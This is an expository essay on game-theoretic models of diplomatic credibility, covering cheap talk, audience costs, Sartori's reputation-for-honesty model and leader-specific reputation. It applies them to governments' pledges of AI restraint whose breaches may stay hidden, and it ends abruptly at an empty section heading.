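# Reputation for Honesty as the Source of Credible Diplomatic Statements, and What It Means for Pledges of AI Restraint

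## Why a state's word is hard to believe, and the answer from reputation

A state has a reputation for honesty when other states expect, from its past conduct, that its next statement will be true. Political scientists use this idea to explain why governments put great effort into notes, speeches and private warnings, and why other governments sometimes act on them, even though such statements are easy to issue. Anne Sartori argues that a government caught lying loses, for a time, its power to persuade, and that governments value this power enough to tell the truth most of the time. Her argument is mainly about threats. It is harder to say whether it also covers promises of restraint, including those that governments have begun to make about artificial intelligence (AI), because a broken promise of that kind can stay hidden for years.

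### Why asking does not work

In July 1914 Germany backed an Austrian attack on Serbia without knowing whether Russia and Britain would fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon introduced a general problem with the question of why German leaders did not simply ask the two countries. A true answer, had the Germans believed it, might have spared all three countries the war.

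In Fearon's model, state A can seize part of something it disputes with state B, and B then either accepts the loss or goes to war to reverse it. Both know how strong the two armies are, but A does not know how much B minds the costs of fighting. In an invented example, the disputed territory is worth 100 to each side, each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and war costs A 10. War costs B either 5 (a resolute B) or 30 (a reluctant B). The resolute B expects 45 from fighting, so A can take up to 55 without provoking it. The reluctant B expects only 20, so A can take up to 80. If A thinks the two equally likely, taking 55 guarantees it 55, while taking 80 yields 80 half the time and a war worth 40 the other half, for an average of 60. A therefore takes 80 and accepts an even chance of war. If war comes, A ends up 15 worse off than if it had known B was resolute and taken only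 55.

Now suppose that B can speak before A moves. The resolute B will say that it will fight if A takes more than 55. The reluctant B will say the same, because if A believes the threat, B keeps 45 instead of 20. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and takes 80 as before. Fearon proves a general version of this result for announcements that do not themselves change either side's payoffs. In any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) where A does not choose at random among demands, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

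The diplomacy of July 1914 fits this closely. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". On Fearon's reading, Russia's motive to exaggerate was reason enough for Jagow to discount the warning in advance, whatever Russia's record of past statements. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, feared that France and Britain would think Germany was bluffing when it said that mobilization meant war.

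A bluff is a threat or pledge that the speaker does not intend to carry out. A house buyer who vows to walk away unless the price drops, but would pay the asking price, is bluffing. Russia and Germany were not bluffing, but a sincere warning uses the same words as a bluff.

### When talk can carry information

Economists call an announcement like B's cheap talk, meaning a message that changes nobody's payoff directly and matters only if it changes what the listener believes. Such a message can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm that does not. The firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only if she were able enough for it, she tells the firm how able she is and the firm believes her, since a mistake would hurt them both. If the demanding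 job pays better and the firm cannot easily monitor performance, Sally wants it whatever her ability, so she always claims high ability and the firm learns nothing from the claim.

Between these extremes, talk can carry rough information. Suppose a job applicant wants to exaggerate only a little. If the firm sorts claims into a few broad bands, and the next band up would land her in a job she cannot handle, she reports the right band. But if a speaker wants the same response no matter what is true, no equilibrium conveys information, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk*. Farrell and Rabin add that even when interests agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker might as well babble, though they think it absurd to expect this of people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other.

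Like Sally when she wants the better-paid job, State B in the 1914 problem has a reason to misrepresent itself. Its word can be credible only if something changes its incentives so that a reluctant B would rather not claim to be resolute.

One way a state can make its claim believable is to attach a cost to it. Fearon lists five common methods: adding to its arsenal, calling up its forces, joining a formal alliance, keeping soldiers stationed abroad, and arranging matters so that its leaders will suffer politically at home if the announcement turns out to be false. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) sorts such signals into sinking costs, where the state spends money up front, and tying hands, where it arranges to suffer later if it does not follow through. The domestic version of tying hands is the audience cost, the penalty a leader suffers at home for not keeping a promise,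 such as when a prime minister tells parliament that the country will defend an ally, then stands aside and loses the next election over it. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) argues that these costs grow as a public confrontation goes on, and that democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

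Scholars dispute how often states tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from the main crises of the Cold War that leaders avoid doing so, because a leader who cannot back out may have to fight the wrong war. If he is right, much of what states tell each other in a crisis does not bind them, and its credibility has to come from somewhere else. Audience costs also do little to make private diplomatic statements credible, because voters don't hear them.

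### Words that have to work again

The reputational answer is that a state's statements can be believed because the state wants to be believed in later disputes. A state has many disputes over the years and cares much more about some than others. If it bluffs in a dispute it hardly cares about and the rival calls the bluff, other governments discount what it says afterward, including in the next dispute, which may be one it would fight over. It then has to fight or give way where a warning might have been enough. A state that foresees this may prefer to admit that it cares little about the minor dispute.

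Sartori formalized this idea in *The Might of the Pen* (2002), which models diplomacy as cheap talk in an endlessly repeated game where similar states face different situations over time. A state caught bluffing has more trouble being believed for a while, and so more trouble getting what it wants. She concluded that international signaling does not require domestic audience costs, and that military strength is not the only way to build credibility. Her later book, *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), argues that diplomacy works because it is so valuable that states take care not to spoil it. China's unheeded warnings before it entered the Korean War in 1950 have become a standard test of the idea.

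This does not contradict Fearon's proof, which covers a single encounter. Fearon himself noted that the conclusion changes if repeated interactions in sufficiently similar contexts are likely enough to support a reputation. Robert Trager, in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, counts Sartori's reputation mechanism as one of several by which private and costless exchanges, even between adversaries, can change what states believe about each other. He also allows that in highly adversarial contexts, costless threats sometimes cannot change the other side's perceptions.

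The reputational answer works only if the state cares enough about future disputes to give up a gain today, and if somebody would find out that it lied.

### Honesty is not resolve

When politicians defend their country's credibility, they usually mean its reputation for resolve rather than for honesty. A reputation for resolve is others' expectation that a state will fight or make sacrifices. According to Matthew Cebul, most scholarship on coercion explains credible threats by power and by this reputation. The American government sacrificed a great deal for it in Vietnam. A 1965 Defense Department memo attributed 70 percent of the justification for staying there to protecting the country's reputation.

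A state's reputation for resolve and its reputation for honesty can move in opposite directions. A state that disputes a fishing ground and an island with its neighbour might say openly that the fishing ground is not worth a fight, and give way. Observers learn that it concedes some things, which may hurt its reputation for resolve, but also that it described its own intentions correctly. When it later says that it will fight for the island, they have a reason to believe it that they would lack if it had threatened to fight for the fishing ground and then backed down. Conversely, a government that promises its neighbour peace and then invades shows resolve but ruins its reputation for honesty.

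Evidence about one reputation is therefore not automatically evidence about the other. *What American Credibility Myth*, by the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, reports that across many historical disputes, countries that gave in to an opponent's demands were twice as likely to face a further challenge as countries that stood firm or fought. They interpret this as the effect of a reputation for resolve, against sceptics such as Jonathan Mercer, who concluded in *Reputation and International Politics* from a series of crises before the First World War that a reputation is not worth fighting for. But the comparison, as they describe it, sorts countries by whether they gave in, so a country that swore to fight and then gave in counts the same as one that never claimed to care. The finding is some evidence that concessions invite challenges, but it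 doesn't show how much of the added risk came from the concession and how much from a broken threat.

The honest state may attract a new challenger by openly giving up the fishing ground, and Sartori's argument needs the later benefit of being believed to outweigh that harm. However, a reputation for honesty may be easier to carry from one dispute to the next than a reputation for resolve. In the working paper *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, Sartori (2016) finds that when a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change or differ between disputes, it does not acquire a reputation for resolve that affects later challengers. Standing firm over fish is weak evidence that a state would fight over islands, but a state can be truthful about both even if it cares more about one.

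### Threats and pledges face different tests

A restraint pledge is a state's declaration that it will not do something it could do, as when a government able to build a nuclear weapon declares that it will not test one. Like a threat, a pledge is hard to believe on words alone. States that mean to keep a pledge and states that mean to break it both gain if a rival believes them, so both will make one.

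The test is different, though, because the target of a threat can find out whether it is a bluff by doing what was forbidden. If A lands on the island, B either fights or does not, and every government watching learns which, often within days. A bluff that frightens A off may never be discovered, but B cannot count on that, because A decides whether to land.

A state that makes a pledge decides for itself whether to keep it, and its rival cannot force it to reveal that decision. The rival can only look for a breach with satellites, inspectors or spies, and hope for defectors. Until it finds one, it sees the same thing whether or not the state is keeping the pledge. Discovering a breach after it has happened is called ex post detection, and it may take years or never happen.

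This weakens both the reputational penalty for lying and the reputational reward for honesty. A state that lies may never suffer the penalty, or may suffer it only after the leader who lied has left office. An honest state earns little credit for restraint that nobody can see. Audience costs have the same problem, because voters cannot punish a breach they have not heard of. Believing a false pledge is also often a worse mistake than believing a false threat. A state that believes a false threat gives up something it might have kept, but one that believes a false pledge may discover that its rival has the weapon and that it is too late to respond.

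A pledge can also fail without any lie. A government may promise sincerely and break its promise five years later, under new leaders or new fears. Fearon treated this as a separate cause of war, the commitment problem, in which no state can guarantee that it will keep a bargain in the future. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both of Fearon's causes to a race for artificial superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem is the more dangerous of the two. A reputation for honesty helps with this problem only if other governments punish changes of mind as they punish lies.

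Most treaties formalize a pledge without providing an enforcer. In *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, Andrew Blandford (2011) observes that direct sanctions for breaking international law are rare, so the case for compliance often rests on a vague estimate of "reputational costs". Legal scholars in the rationalist tradition define these as the losses a state suffers from being excluded from future treaties. Blandford thinks this definition is too narrow, and notes that it might make international law seem powerless where security is at stake. Pledges about AI face the same lack of enforcement.

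### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can establish whether honest talk is an equilibrium, and how patient a state must be, or how likely discovery must be, for it to remain one. They cannot show that governments reason this way. To test that, researchers can use statistical data on past disputes to check whether states that bluffed and lost did worse the next time. But these data include only disputes that happened. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that reputation should matter most before a crisis starts, when a potential challenger has little other information, so a study confined to crises will tend to understate its effect.

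Archives give closer evidence of what leaders thought, because historians can see whether officials who received a warning discussed the sender's record. If the documents do not mention that record, the omission is hard to interpret, because, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue, officials may discuss a rival's resolve at length without mentioning the past behaviour from which they inferred it. Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides who lies and who finds out, and can measure belief before and after. However, they use volunteers and small stakes instead of governments and wars.

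Past arms pledges are the closest precedent for pledges of AI restraint, since some governments broke theirs in secret and other governments found out. These cases can show how long a breach stayed hidden and what the exposed state lost. But the record is unavoidably biased, because a breach that nobody discovered looks like a kept promise. The record on AI is only a few years old. It can show what governments have been willing to say, and in what words, but very little yet about whether they meant it.

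## How the game theory of honest threats works

Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* uses a repeated game to calculate whether a state's wish to be believed later is strong enough to keep it honest. She warns on MIT's *Research & Publications* page that the article's mathematics contains typos, and refers technical readers to the appendix of *Deterrence by Diplomacy*. But the equations below reproduce the figures she gives for the cases discussed here, and a reader can check most steps with a pocket calculator.

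### The rules of the game

In each period a challenger wants something that a defender holds, say a strip of border land. Five assumptions describe their situation.

1. Each state knows how much the land is worth to it, and the other does not. The worth can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely.
2. War costs each side T. The challenger wins with probability p, and both sides know T and p.
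3. Threats and admissions are both cheap talk.
4. Both states' values are new in every dispute. A defender that cared a great deal last time may care very little this time, and its earlier behaviour gives no clue.
5. There is no known last dispute. States care about later disputes, but less than about today's. A payoff one period from now is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

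Every dispute runs in the same order. Both states learn what the land is worth to them. The defender either threatens to fight for it or admits that it will not. The challenger then demands the land or leaves it alone. If it demands the land, the defender either fights or gives way. With v for the land's value to the defender and c for its value to the challenger, the payoffs are:

| Outcome | Defender gets | Challenger gets |
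|---|---|---|
| No demand | v | 0 |
| Demand, and the defender gives way | 0 | c |
| War | (1 − p)v − T | pc − T |

The game also links the disputes through reputation. If a defender threatens to fight and then gives way, other states see that it bluffed and ignore whatever it says for the next two periods, after which they believe it again. A defender that admits it will not fight, and then gives way, keeps its reputation. So does a defender whose bluff works, because nobody finds out it was bluffing.

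### Who concedes, who bluffs and who fights

It is easiest to begin at the end. Suppose the defender has threatened and the challenger has demanded the land anyway. War gives the defender (1 − p)v − T and preserves its reputation. Giving way leaves it with nothing today and costs it R, the value of the reputation, which is what a state loses, counted from today, when others catch it lying and ignore its words for a time. So it fights if

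(1 − p)v − T ≥ −R,

that is, if v is at least

m = (T − R)/(1 − p).

A defender with no reputation to protect would fight only if v were at least q = T/(1 − p). A defender that wants to keep being believed has a lower threshold, so it will fight for some things it would otherwise give up.

Now go back to the choice of words. If the defender admits that it will not fight, every challenger demands the land, and the defender ends with nothing but its reputation. If it threatens without meaning it, there is a chance j that the challenger stays away, in which case the defender keeps land worth v. With chance 1 − j the challenger calls the bluff and the defender loses R. Bluffing beats admitting if jv is greater than (1 − j)R. The two are equal at

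l = ((1 − j)/j) × R.

This gives three bands of behaviour. A defender that values the land below l concedes, admitting that it will not fight. If its valuation is between l and m, it threatens to fight but gives way if challenged. If its valuation is above m, it threatens to fight and does so if challenged. A larger R raises l and lowers m, which narrows the bluffing band.

In one case from Sartori's table, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.4 and each has an even chance of winning (T = 0.4, p = 0.5). In equilibrium R is about 0.11 and j is 0.31, so m = 0.58 and l is about 0.25. A defender that values the land at 0.2 would, on average, gain 0.06 from bluffing and lose 0.08 in reputation, so it concedes. One that values the land at 0.4 would gain 0.12 on average against the same expected loss, so it bluffs. At 0.7, war is worth −0.05, which is better than losing 0.11 in reputation, so the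 defender threatens and fights. At 0.9, war is worth 0.05, so the defender would fight even if it had no reputation to protect.

The 31 percent comes from the challenger's side. A challenger that hears a threat knows that the defender's value is somewhere between 0.25 and 1, and that it will fight only if the value is above 0.58. Of every 100 threats, 56 are therefore sincere and 44 are bluffs. A challenger that goes ahead gets the land peacefully with probability 0.44 and a war with probability 0.56. Its expected payoff is

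0.44c + 0.56(0.5c − 0.4) = 0.72c − 0.22,

which is positive only if c is above 0.31. Since all values are equally likely, 31 percent of challengers stay away. The defenders' bands depend on this figure and the figure depends on the bands, so Sartori has to solve for both together.

The same calculation applies to a state that has just been caught bluffing. While other states ignore what it says, conceding does no further damage to its reputation, so it fights only when v is above q = 0.80, which happens in a fifth of disputes. At those odds, a challenger stays away only if its own value is below o = 0.09. The state therefore deters 9 percent of challengers with or without a threat, compared with the 31 percent that a state in good standing deters with a threat.

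Threats work in this example even though nearly half of them are false. The defenders who care least have already admitted it, so a threat shows that the defender isn't one of them. A threat also puts the defender's reputation at stake, which raises the share of defenders who would fight from 20 percent to 42 percent. In Sartori's model, a defender loses little by making a threat, but backing down later does serious damage to its reputation.

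### What the reputation is worth

The value of the reputation is not an assumption in this model. It comes out of the later disputes. Write w1 for the total a state expects from all future disputes if others believe it, and w2 for the total if they are going to ignore it for the next two periods. Then

R = δ(w1 − w2).

In the example, averaging over all the values it might have, a defender that others believe gets 0.144 from a dispute, and one that others ignore gets 0.054. The gap of 0.09 overstates the advantage, because a state in good standing sometimes bluffs and gets caught. Here that happens in 23 percent of its disputes, since a third of defenders bluff and 69 percent of challengers call them. Each time it loses R. The net advantage per period is therefore 0.09 − 0.23R, and being ignored for two periods costs that amount twice, discounted once for the first period and twice for the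 second:

R = (δ + δ²)(0.09 − 0.23R).

With δ = 0.9, R = 0.11 on a scale where the most valuable land is worth 1 and a war costs 0.4. Because R covers only a little over a quarter of the cost of a war, a defender protects its reputation when the land is of middling value but not when it hardly wants the land.

States in this world also lose their credibility often. A defender that is caught bluffing in 23 percent of disputes, and is then ignored for two periods each time, spends about a third of its time without being believed. A reputation for honesty can make diplomacy useful even if it does not keep states honest most of the times they are tempted to bluff.

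When the losses from war are small (T = 0.1) and the odds are still even, only about 5 percent of threats are bluffs, but reputation has little to do with it. A defender would fight for anything worth more than 0.2 to it even if others ignored its threats, so few defenders have reason to bluff. Challengers usually call those bluffs because they do not much fear war. A reputation is worth less than 0.03, and a threat deters about 18 percent of challengers, against 13 percent for a state whose threats others ignore. A high rate of kept threats is therefore weak evidence that a state values its reputation, since states can be truthful because they lose little by being honest.

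### Why talk can bring more war

In Sartori's game, war becomes more common at T = 0.4 when states can talk to each other, even though a believable warning could have prevented war in Fearon's one-off crisis. If states ignore each other's words, war requires a defender above 0.80 and a challenger above 0.09, which happens in 18 percent of disputes. If they listen, it requires a defender above 0.58 and a challenger above 0.31, which happens in 29 percent.

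Challengers with values between 0.09 and 0.31 now stay away from defenders who would have fought them, which prevents war in about 4 disputes out of 100. But defenders with values between 0.58 and 0.80 now fight after a threat when they would previously have given way, which adds war in about 15 out of 100. Reputation itself causes the added wars. These defenders would rather not fight for the land alone, but they have said they will fight and want to be believed in later disputes.

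Challengers do worse against states they believe. The average challenger gets 0.25 from a dispute with a state it believes, compared with 0.37 from one with a state it ignores. This loss is larger than the defender's gain from being believed, so the two sides together do slightly worse. It still makes sense for any single challenger to listen, because the defender's threat does make war more likely.

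How much talking changes the risk of war depends on the parameter values. With T = 0.1, war follows in about 69 percent of disputes whether or not states can talk. The theory therefore explains how a state gets its way by speaking, but it does not follow that honest diplomacy keeps the peace.

### More than one way to play

The same game has an equilibrium in which threats carry no information. If every state ignores every threat, a state that threatens and backs down loses nothing, since nobody was going to listen next time. R is zero, so defenders have no reason to choose their words carefully, and other states are right to ignore them. States play this equilibrium during Sartori's two periods of punishment. The punishment is credible because a state being punished loses nothing by lying, so others have no reason to listen to it.

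In another equilibrium, at the opposite end, challengers expect every threat to be true. With T = 0.4 and p = 0.5, they then go ahead only if their value is above 0.8, so a threat deters 80 percent of them. Being believed becomes far more valuable, since a believed defender gets 0.37 per dispute and an ignored one gets 0.05. Being ignored for two periods would lose a defender 0.55, which is more than the cost of a war. A defender that has threatened will therefore always fight, and the challengers' expectation is correct. Only defenders with values below 0.09 admit that they will concede.

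So identical states with identical costs, odds and patience can end up in three quite different worlds.

| With T = 0.4, p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | Nobody listens | Threats are partly true | All threats are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of threats that are bluffs | threats carry no information | 44% | 0% |
| Challengers who stay away after a threat | 9% | 31% | 80% |
| Chance of war in a dispute | 18% | 29% | 18% |
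| Value of the reputation (R) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

In Sartori's model, the value of a reputation for honesty depends on how much honesty states already expect from each other, and the game does not determine that expectation. Farrell and Rabin's reason for dismissing babbling equilibria, in which statements are ignored, does not apply here, because states in a territorial dispute have a reason to deceive each other. The model shows that reputation can support credible threats between rivals, but not that it will. A government alone cannot bring about an equilibrium in which threats are believed, because its rivals must also take its statements seriously.

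The results also depend on the assumed length of the punishment. If other states ignored a bluffer for one period instead of two, the reputation would be worth only 0.29, even if every threat were true. For every threat to be true, it has to be worth at least 0.36, because that is what the least interested defender who threatens would lose by going to war. The partly honest equilibrium would disappear too, and talk would convey nothing with these parameter values. Longer punishments work better in the model, but the theory does not explain why governments would settle on two periods or how they would all stop ignoring a state at the same moment.

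Reputation in this model also depends on a state's situation, since all states have the same character. A state caught bluffing happened to face a dispute it cared about too little to fight over and too much to give up. Others stop listening to it because, for the time being, it has nothing to lose by lying. If some real governments are habitually deceitful, one exposed lie would be evidence of character, and distrust might last much longer than two periods.

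Finally, the game assumes that everyone sees immediately whether a threatened defender fights. This assumption doesn't hold when announcements are public but breaches are hidden, and R is smaller without it.

### When resolve carries over

Sartori's fourth assumption, that values are new in every dispute, keeps reputation for resolve out of the game. A state that fought last time is no more likely than any other to want to fight this time, so nobody learns about its resolve from its past. But real disputes often resemble each other, and a country that fought for one island probably cares about the neighbouring one.

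In her later working paper, Sartori models a defender that faces two disputes in a row, with some probability that its willingness to fight stays the same. A reputation for resolve can't form if that willingness changes too much between disputes, or too little. A resolute defender can stand out by refusing a low offer only if an irresolute one would accept it and so reveal its weakness. If the weakness will last, revealing it greatly harms the irresolute defender, which would then accept only a larger offer than the challenger is willing to make. Reputations for resolve therefore matter most when a state's willingness to fight partly carries over from one dispute to the next.

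A small addition to the 2002 game suggests how reputations for honesty and for resolve combine. Suppose that a defender that concedes, whether openly or after a failed bluff, loses a further amount a because others now think it weak. With j and R held fixed, the same steps as above show that the lower threshold l falls by a and the upper threshold m falls by a/(1 − p). With even odds and a = 0.05, l drops from 0.25 to 0.20 and m from 0.58 to 0.48. Fewer defenders admit that they do not care, more of them fight, and a smaller share of threats are bluffs. The theory is hard to test where disputes are alike, because a state that carries out its threats there protects both reputations at once. A reputation for honesty should be easiest to detect in disputes so different that a state's resolve in one is a poor guide to its resolve in the next.

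### Whether the country or its leader holds the reputation

Sartori's game treats a state as a single, permanent actor. Governments change, though, so it matters whether a new leader inherits the reputation of one who lied. *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith 2002) compares a world in which the record for honesty belongs to the country with one in which it belongs to the individual leader. It gives the same account as Sartori of why leaders keep their word, and adds that when the record belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove one whom other states have caught bluffing.

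McGillivray and Smith (2008), in *Punishing the Prince*, set out a reduced version of this model. The crisis is the same as Sartori's, and the mathematics is nearly identical. A state that has promised to resist fights if v is at least (k − Z)/(1 − p), where k is the cost of war and Z is the value of an honest reputation. This threshold is Sartori's m. In the version with bluffing, the state makes the promise if v is at least αZ/(1 − α), where α is the chance that the rival attacks anyway. This threshold is Sartori's l. One difference is that a leader caught bluffing never regains her credibility.

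McGillivray and Smith concentrate on when threats are fully believable. A defender that means to fight if attacked gains from promising to resist if

(1 − α)v + α((1 − p)v − k) ≥ 0,

that is, if v is at least kα/(1 − pα). After promising, it will actually fight only if v is at least (k − Z)/(1 − p). All promises are honest if anyone who wants to make one would also keep it, so the condition is

kα/(1 − pα) ≥ (k − Z)/(1 − p).

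With k = 0.4 and p = 0.5, a rival that believes the promise attacks with probability 0.2. The left side is then 0.09, so Z must be at least 0.36, the same threshold as before. Below that threshold, some promises are false, so rivals attack more often, which makes the reputation worth less.

A leader who can be removed from office has more reason to keep her promises. Suppose foreign governments refuse to believe a leader they have caught bluffing but are willing to believe her successor. Citizens can then recover Z by replacing her, and they will if they lose less than Z by doing so. She knows this, so she expects to lose Ψ, the value to her of staying in office, if she backs down after a promise. Since the country has Z either way, she compares fighting and keeping her job, worth (1 − p)v − k + Ψ, with backing down and losing it. She fights if v is at least (k − Ψ)/(1 − p). If Ψ is at least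 as large as k, the cost of war, she will keep any promise to resist, however small the issue.

This fixes a weakness in the theory of audience costs. Most accounts assert that voters punish a leader who backs down, although, as McGillivray and Smith point out, punishing her often goes against the voters' own interests. It seems odd for voters to sack a leader for backing down if that was the sensible choice. The new model gives them a selfish reason to do so, because the next leader starts with a clean record. The idea goes back to McGillivray and Smith's *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), which applied it to a repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In that version, governments refuse to cooperate with any leader who has cheated them, and resume cooperating when she is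 gone.

Citizens gain from the arrangement on average because the leader's promise to resist usually deters attack, but they lose when it does not. Suppose a country values the land at 0.1 and its leader's job is worth 0.4 to her. She has promised to resist, and the rival attacks anyway. War is worth −0.35 to the country, which would be better off if she gave way and lost her job. She fights to keep her job because the whole country shares the losses from the war.

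### Do democracies have the more believable word?

The two models disagree about whether democracies make more credible threats. In Sartori's model, R depends on patience, the costs of war and the odds of winning, so a dictatorship that matches a democracy in these can make equally credible threats. In Guisinger and Smith's model, diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home, because citizens can remove a leader who is caught bluffing. Where citizens can't do this, the leader stays in office, other countries keep ignoring her country's statements, and she loses only Z.

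McGillivray and Smith illustrate the democratic side with the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly declared that he would not tolerate offensive weapons in Cuba, and a few weeks later American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles there. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at one in three, yet felt unable to back down. "I think I would have been impeached", he said. Their contrasting example is China, whose threats over Taiwan were not taken very seriously in the late 1990s because, they argue, Chinese leaders face no serious domestic penalty for empty threats.

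Neither case shows which model is right. Americans might have turned on Kennedy because they feared the missiles, not because they worried about whether foreigners would believe his successor, and an ordinary audience cost explains that equally well. If China had often threatened Taiwan without following through, Sartori's theory would also predict that China's threats carry little weight, regardless of its political system.

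The leader's mechanism also weakens as her time in office runs out. Ψ is the value of the years she still expects to serve, so it is small for a president in his last months. Sartori's state avoids this problem as long as whoever speaks for it cares about disputes that arise after he or she has left office. This is a large assumption, and the theory takes it for granted.

Guisinger and Smith's argument depends on foreigners giving a new leader a fresh start. McGillivray and Smith offer some historical support. In 1898, while Spain and the United States were negotiating over Cuba, a newspaper published a private letter from the Spanish minister showing that Spain was bluffing. The minister resigned, but American officials remained wary of Spanish claims, and McGillivray and Smith think that only a new monarch would have helped. George III had deceived President Madison in the past, and before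 the War of 1812 Madison hoped that a regent he could deal with would replace the ailing king. These examples suggest that statesmen sometimes attribute dishonesty to a particular leader rather than to the country. But both concern monarchs, whom voters could not remove, so they don't show whether voters would replace a dishonest leader to restore their country's credibility.

Survey evidence suggests that a new leader gives a country only a partial fresh start. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, reports two experiments on reputations for resolve, one using an abstract conflict between countries A and B and the other a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran. Respondents learned how a country had behaved in an earlier crisis and whether the same leader was still in charge, then judged whether it would stand firm. They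 drew strong conclusions from past behavior even when the leader had changed, and stronger ones when the leader was the same. The extra effect of having the same leader was about half the size of the effect attached to the country.

If honesty worked the same way, replacing a leader caught lying would remove about a third of the damage, and citizens would have much less reason to do so than Guisinger and Smith suppose. But the experiments measured resolve, and people may well treat a lie as more personal than a retreat. The respondents were also members of the public, not officials who deal with foreign governments.

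Renshon and colleagues also found that a leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence over foreign policy. They argue that this makes sense because a dictator's past is a good guide to what a dictatorship will do, while the country's past is a better guide where parliament and parties constrain the leader. This is a problem for the claim about democracies. The countries where citizens can most easily replace a leader are often those where the leader has the least power to decide alone, so a new leader would do least to restore the country's credibility. The problem is smaller in security matters, where, as Renshon and colleagues note, democratic leaders tend to have more freedom to act than in fields such as monetary policy.

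## When a broken pledge is discovered late or never

In Sartori's game, other states see when a state threatens to fight and then backs down. But a government that has promised not to build a weapon can build it secretly and keep repeating the promise. Its wish to be believed later may still keep it honest, but only if others are likely to find out soon enough for the discovery to harm it.

### Announcing an intended action

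Fudenberg, Gao and Pei model promises of this kind in *A reputation for honesty* (2022). A patient player, such as a firm, deals with one short-sighted customer after another. In each period the firm learns its costs and something about which actions are open to it. It announces what it intends to do, and then the customer decides whether to buy and the firm acts. Customers never see the firm's costs or options. They hear the current announcement, and for each earlier period they know only whether the firm did what it had announced.

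Customers also don't know whether a firm is honest or opportunistic. An honest firm chooses announcements that suit it but carries them out whenever it can, while an opportunistic firm announces and does whatever it likes. In Sartori's model, by contrast, all states have the same character and only their situations vary.

In the paper's main example, a customer gains 2 from buying high quality, loses 3 from buying low quality and gets nothing by staying away. The firm's costs are low half the time. Selling high quality earns it 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high, while selling low quality to a trusting customer earns 2 either way. A firm known for always delivering high quality would break even on average. A firm known for telling the truth would promise high quality when its costs are low and admit to low quality when they are high, so that the customer stays away, and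 it would average 0.5. For the same reason, a state benefits from a reputation for honesty in a way it would not from a habit of restraint, because it can renounce one weapon, openly decline to renounce another, and expect others to believe both statements.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient firm of either kind earns nearly what it would earn if it could bind itself to its best plan. This result is stronger than Sartori's because it holds in every equilibrium, while her game also has one in which nobody listens. It requires that any single action or combination of actions sometimes be all the firm has available, and that the firm usually know, when it speaks, what it will be able to do.

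### Why it matters what listeners know

The result fails without the first condition. If both qualities are always possible and everyone knows it, customers might treat any promise of high quality as the mark of a cheat. An honest firm would then never make the promise, because it would have to produce high-quality goods that nobody would buy and would lose money. Only cheats would make it, so the customers' belief would be correct. Both kinds of firm would admit to low quality in every period and deliver it, so the firm would earn nothing and keeping its word would not help.

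Now suppose the firm sometimes has no choice but to deliver high quality, perhaps because a regulator is inspecting it. An honest firm must then sometimes promise high quality, so customers who hear the promise cannot conclude that the firm is a cheat. If they still refuse to buy, they must expect a cheat to break the promise. Every kept promise is then evidence that the firm is not a cheat, and after a limited number of them customers start to believe the firm.

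Some governments that renounce a weapon could not have built it. As long as rivals cannot tell them from governments that could, their truthful pledges make the other governments' pledges more believable. But a restraint pledge concerns something the state could do. If its rivals know that it could, they are like customers who can see that the firm has a free choice. They might still believe the pledge, but the theorem no longer rules out the equilibrium in which they dismiss it.

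The second condition, that the speaker usually knows what it will be able to do, matters because sincere promises can also fail. In 1992 the manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised its workers a share of its domestic profits, but losses in newly acquired foreign operations made the bonuses hard to pay. An observer who sees only that a firm broke its promise cannot tell bad luck from bad faith, so the firm's reputation can decline on average even if it keeps every promise it can. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the damage stays small if such accidents are rare. They may not be rare for governments that promise restraint for decades on behalf of successors they will not choose.

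Their result also holds when customers receive only unreliable reports of whether the firm kept its word, provided that reports of kept and broken promises differ on average. Even a small chance of exposing a secret weapons programme meets this condition. However, the theorem only establishes that some degree of patience is enough, and worse information generally requires more of it. If violations are never exposed, a state that breaks its pledge has the same record as one that keeps it, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

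A cheat might also tamper with its record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a long-lived seller can easily erase a bad deed, but a seller who erases many ends up with a short record. Customers who think the seller may be honest take a long record as a good sign, so a patient opportunist behaves well to build one. Secretly breaking a restraint pledge doesn't shorten a state's record, because a year of hidden cheating looks the same as a year of compliance. This mechanism would work for arms pledges only if states collected positive proof of restraint, such as completed inspections.

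More information does not always help the speaker. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which customers see every past announcement and action, not just whether they matched. The opportunistic firm could earn at least 1.8 per period if it could bind itself, but there is an equilibrium in which it earns only 1.75. Keeping its word is no longer enough, because customers also compare its promises with those an honest firm would have made. Governments are more like these customers than those in the main model, since foreign ministries keep the texts of past pledges, and a ministry that consults them will consider which promises a rival has kept as well as how many.

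### Saving up credibility and spending it

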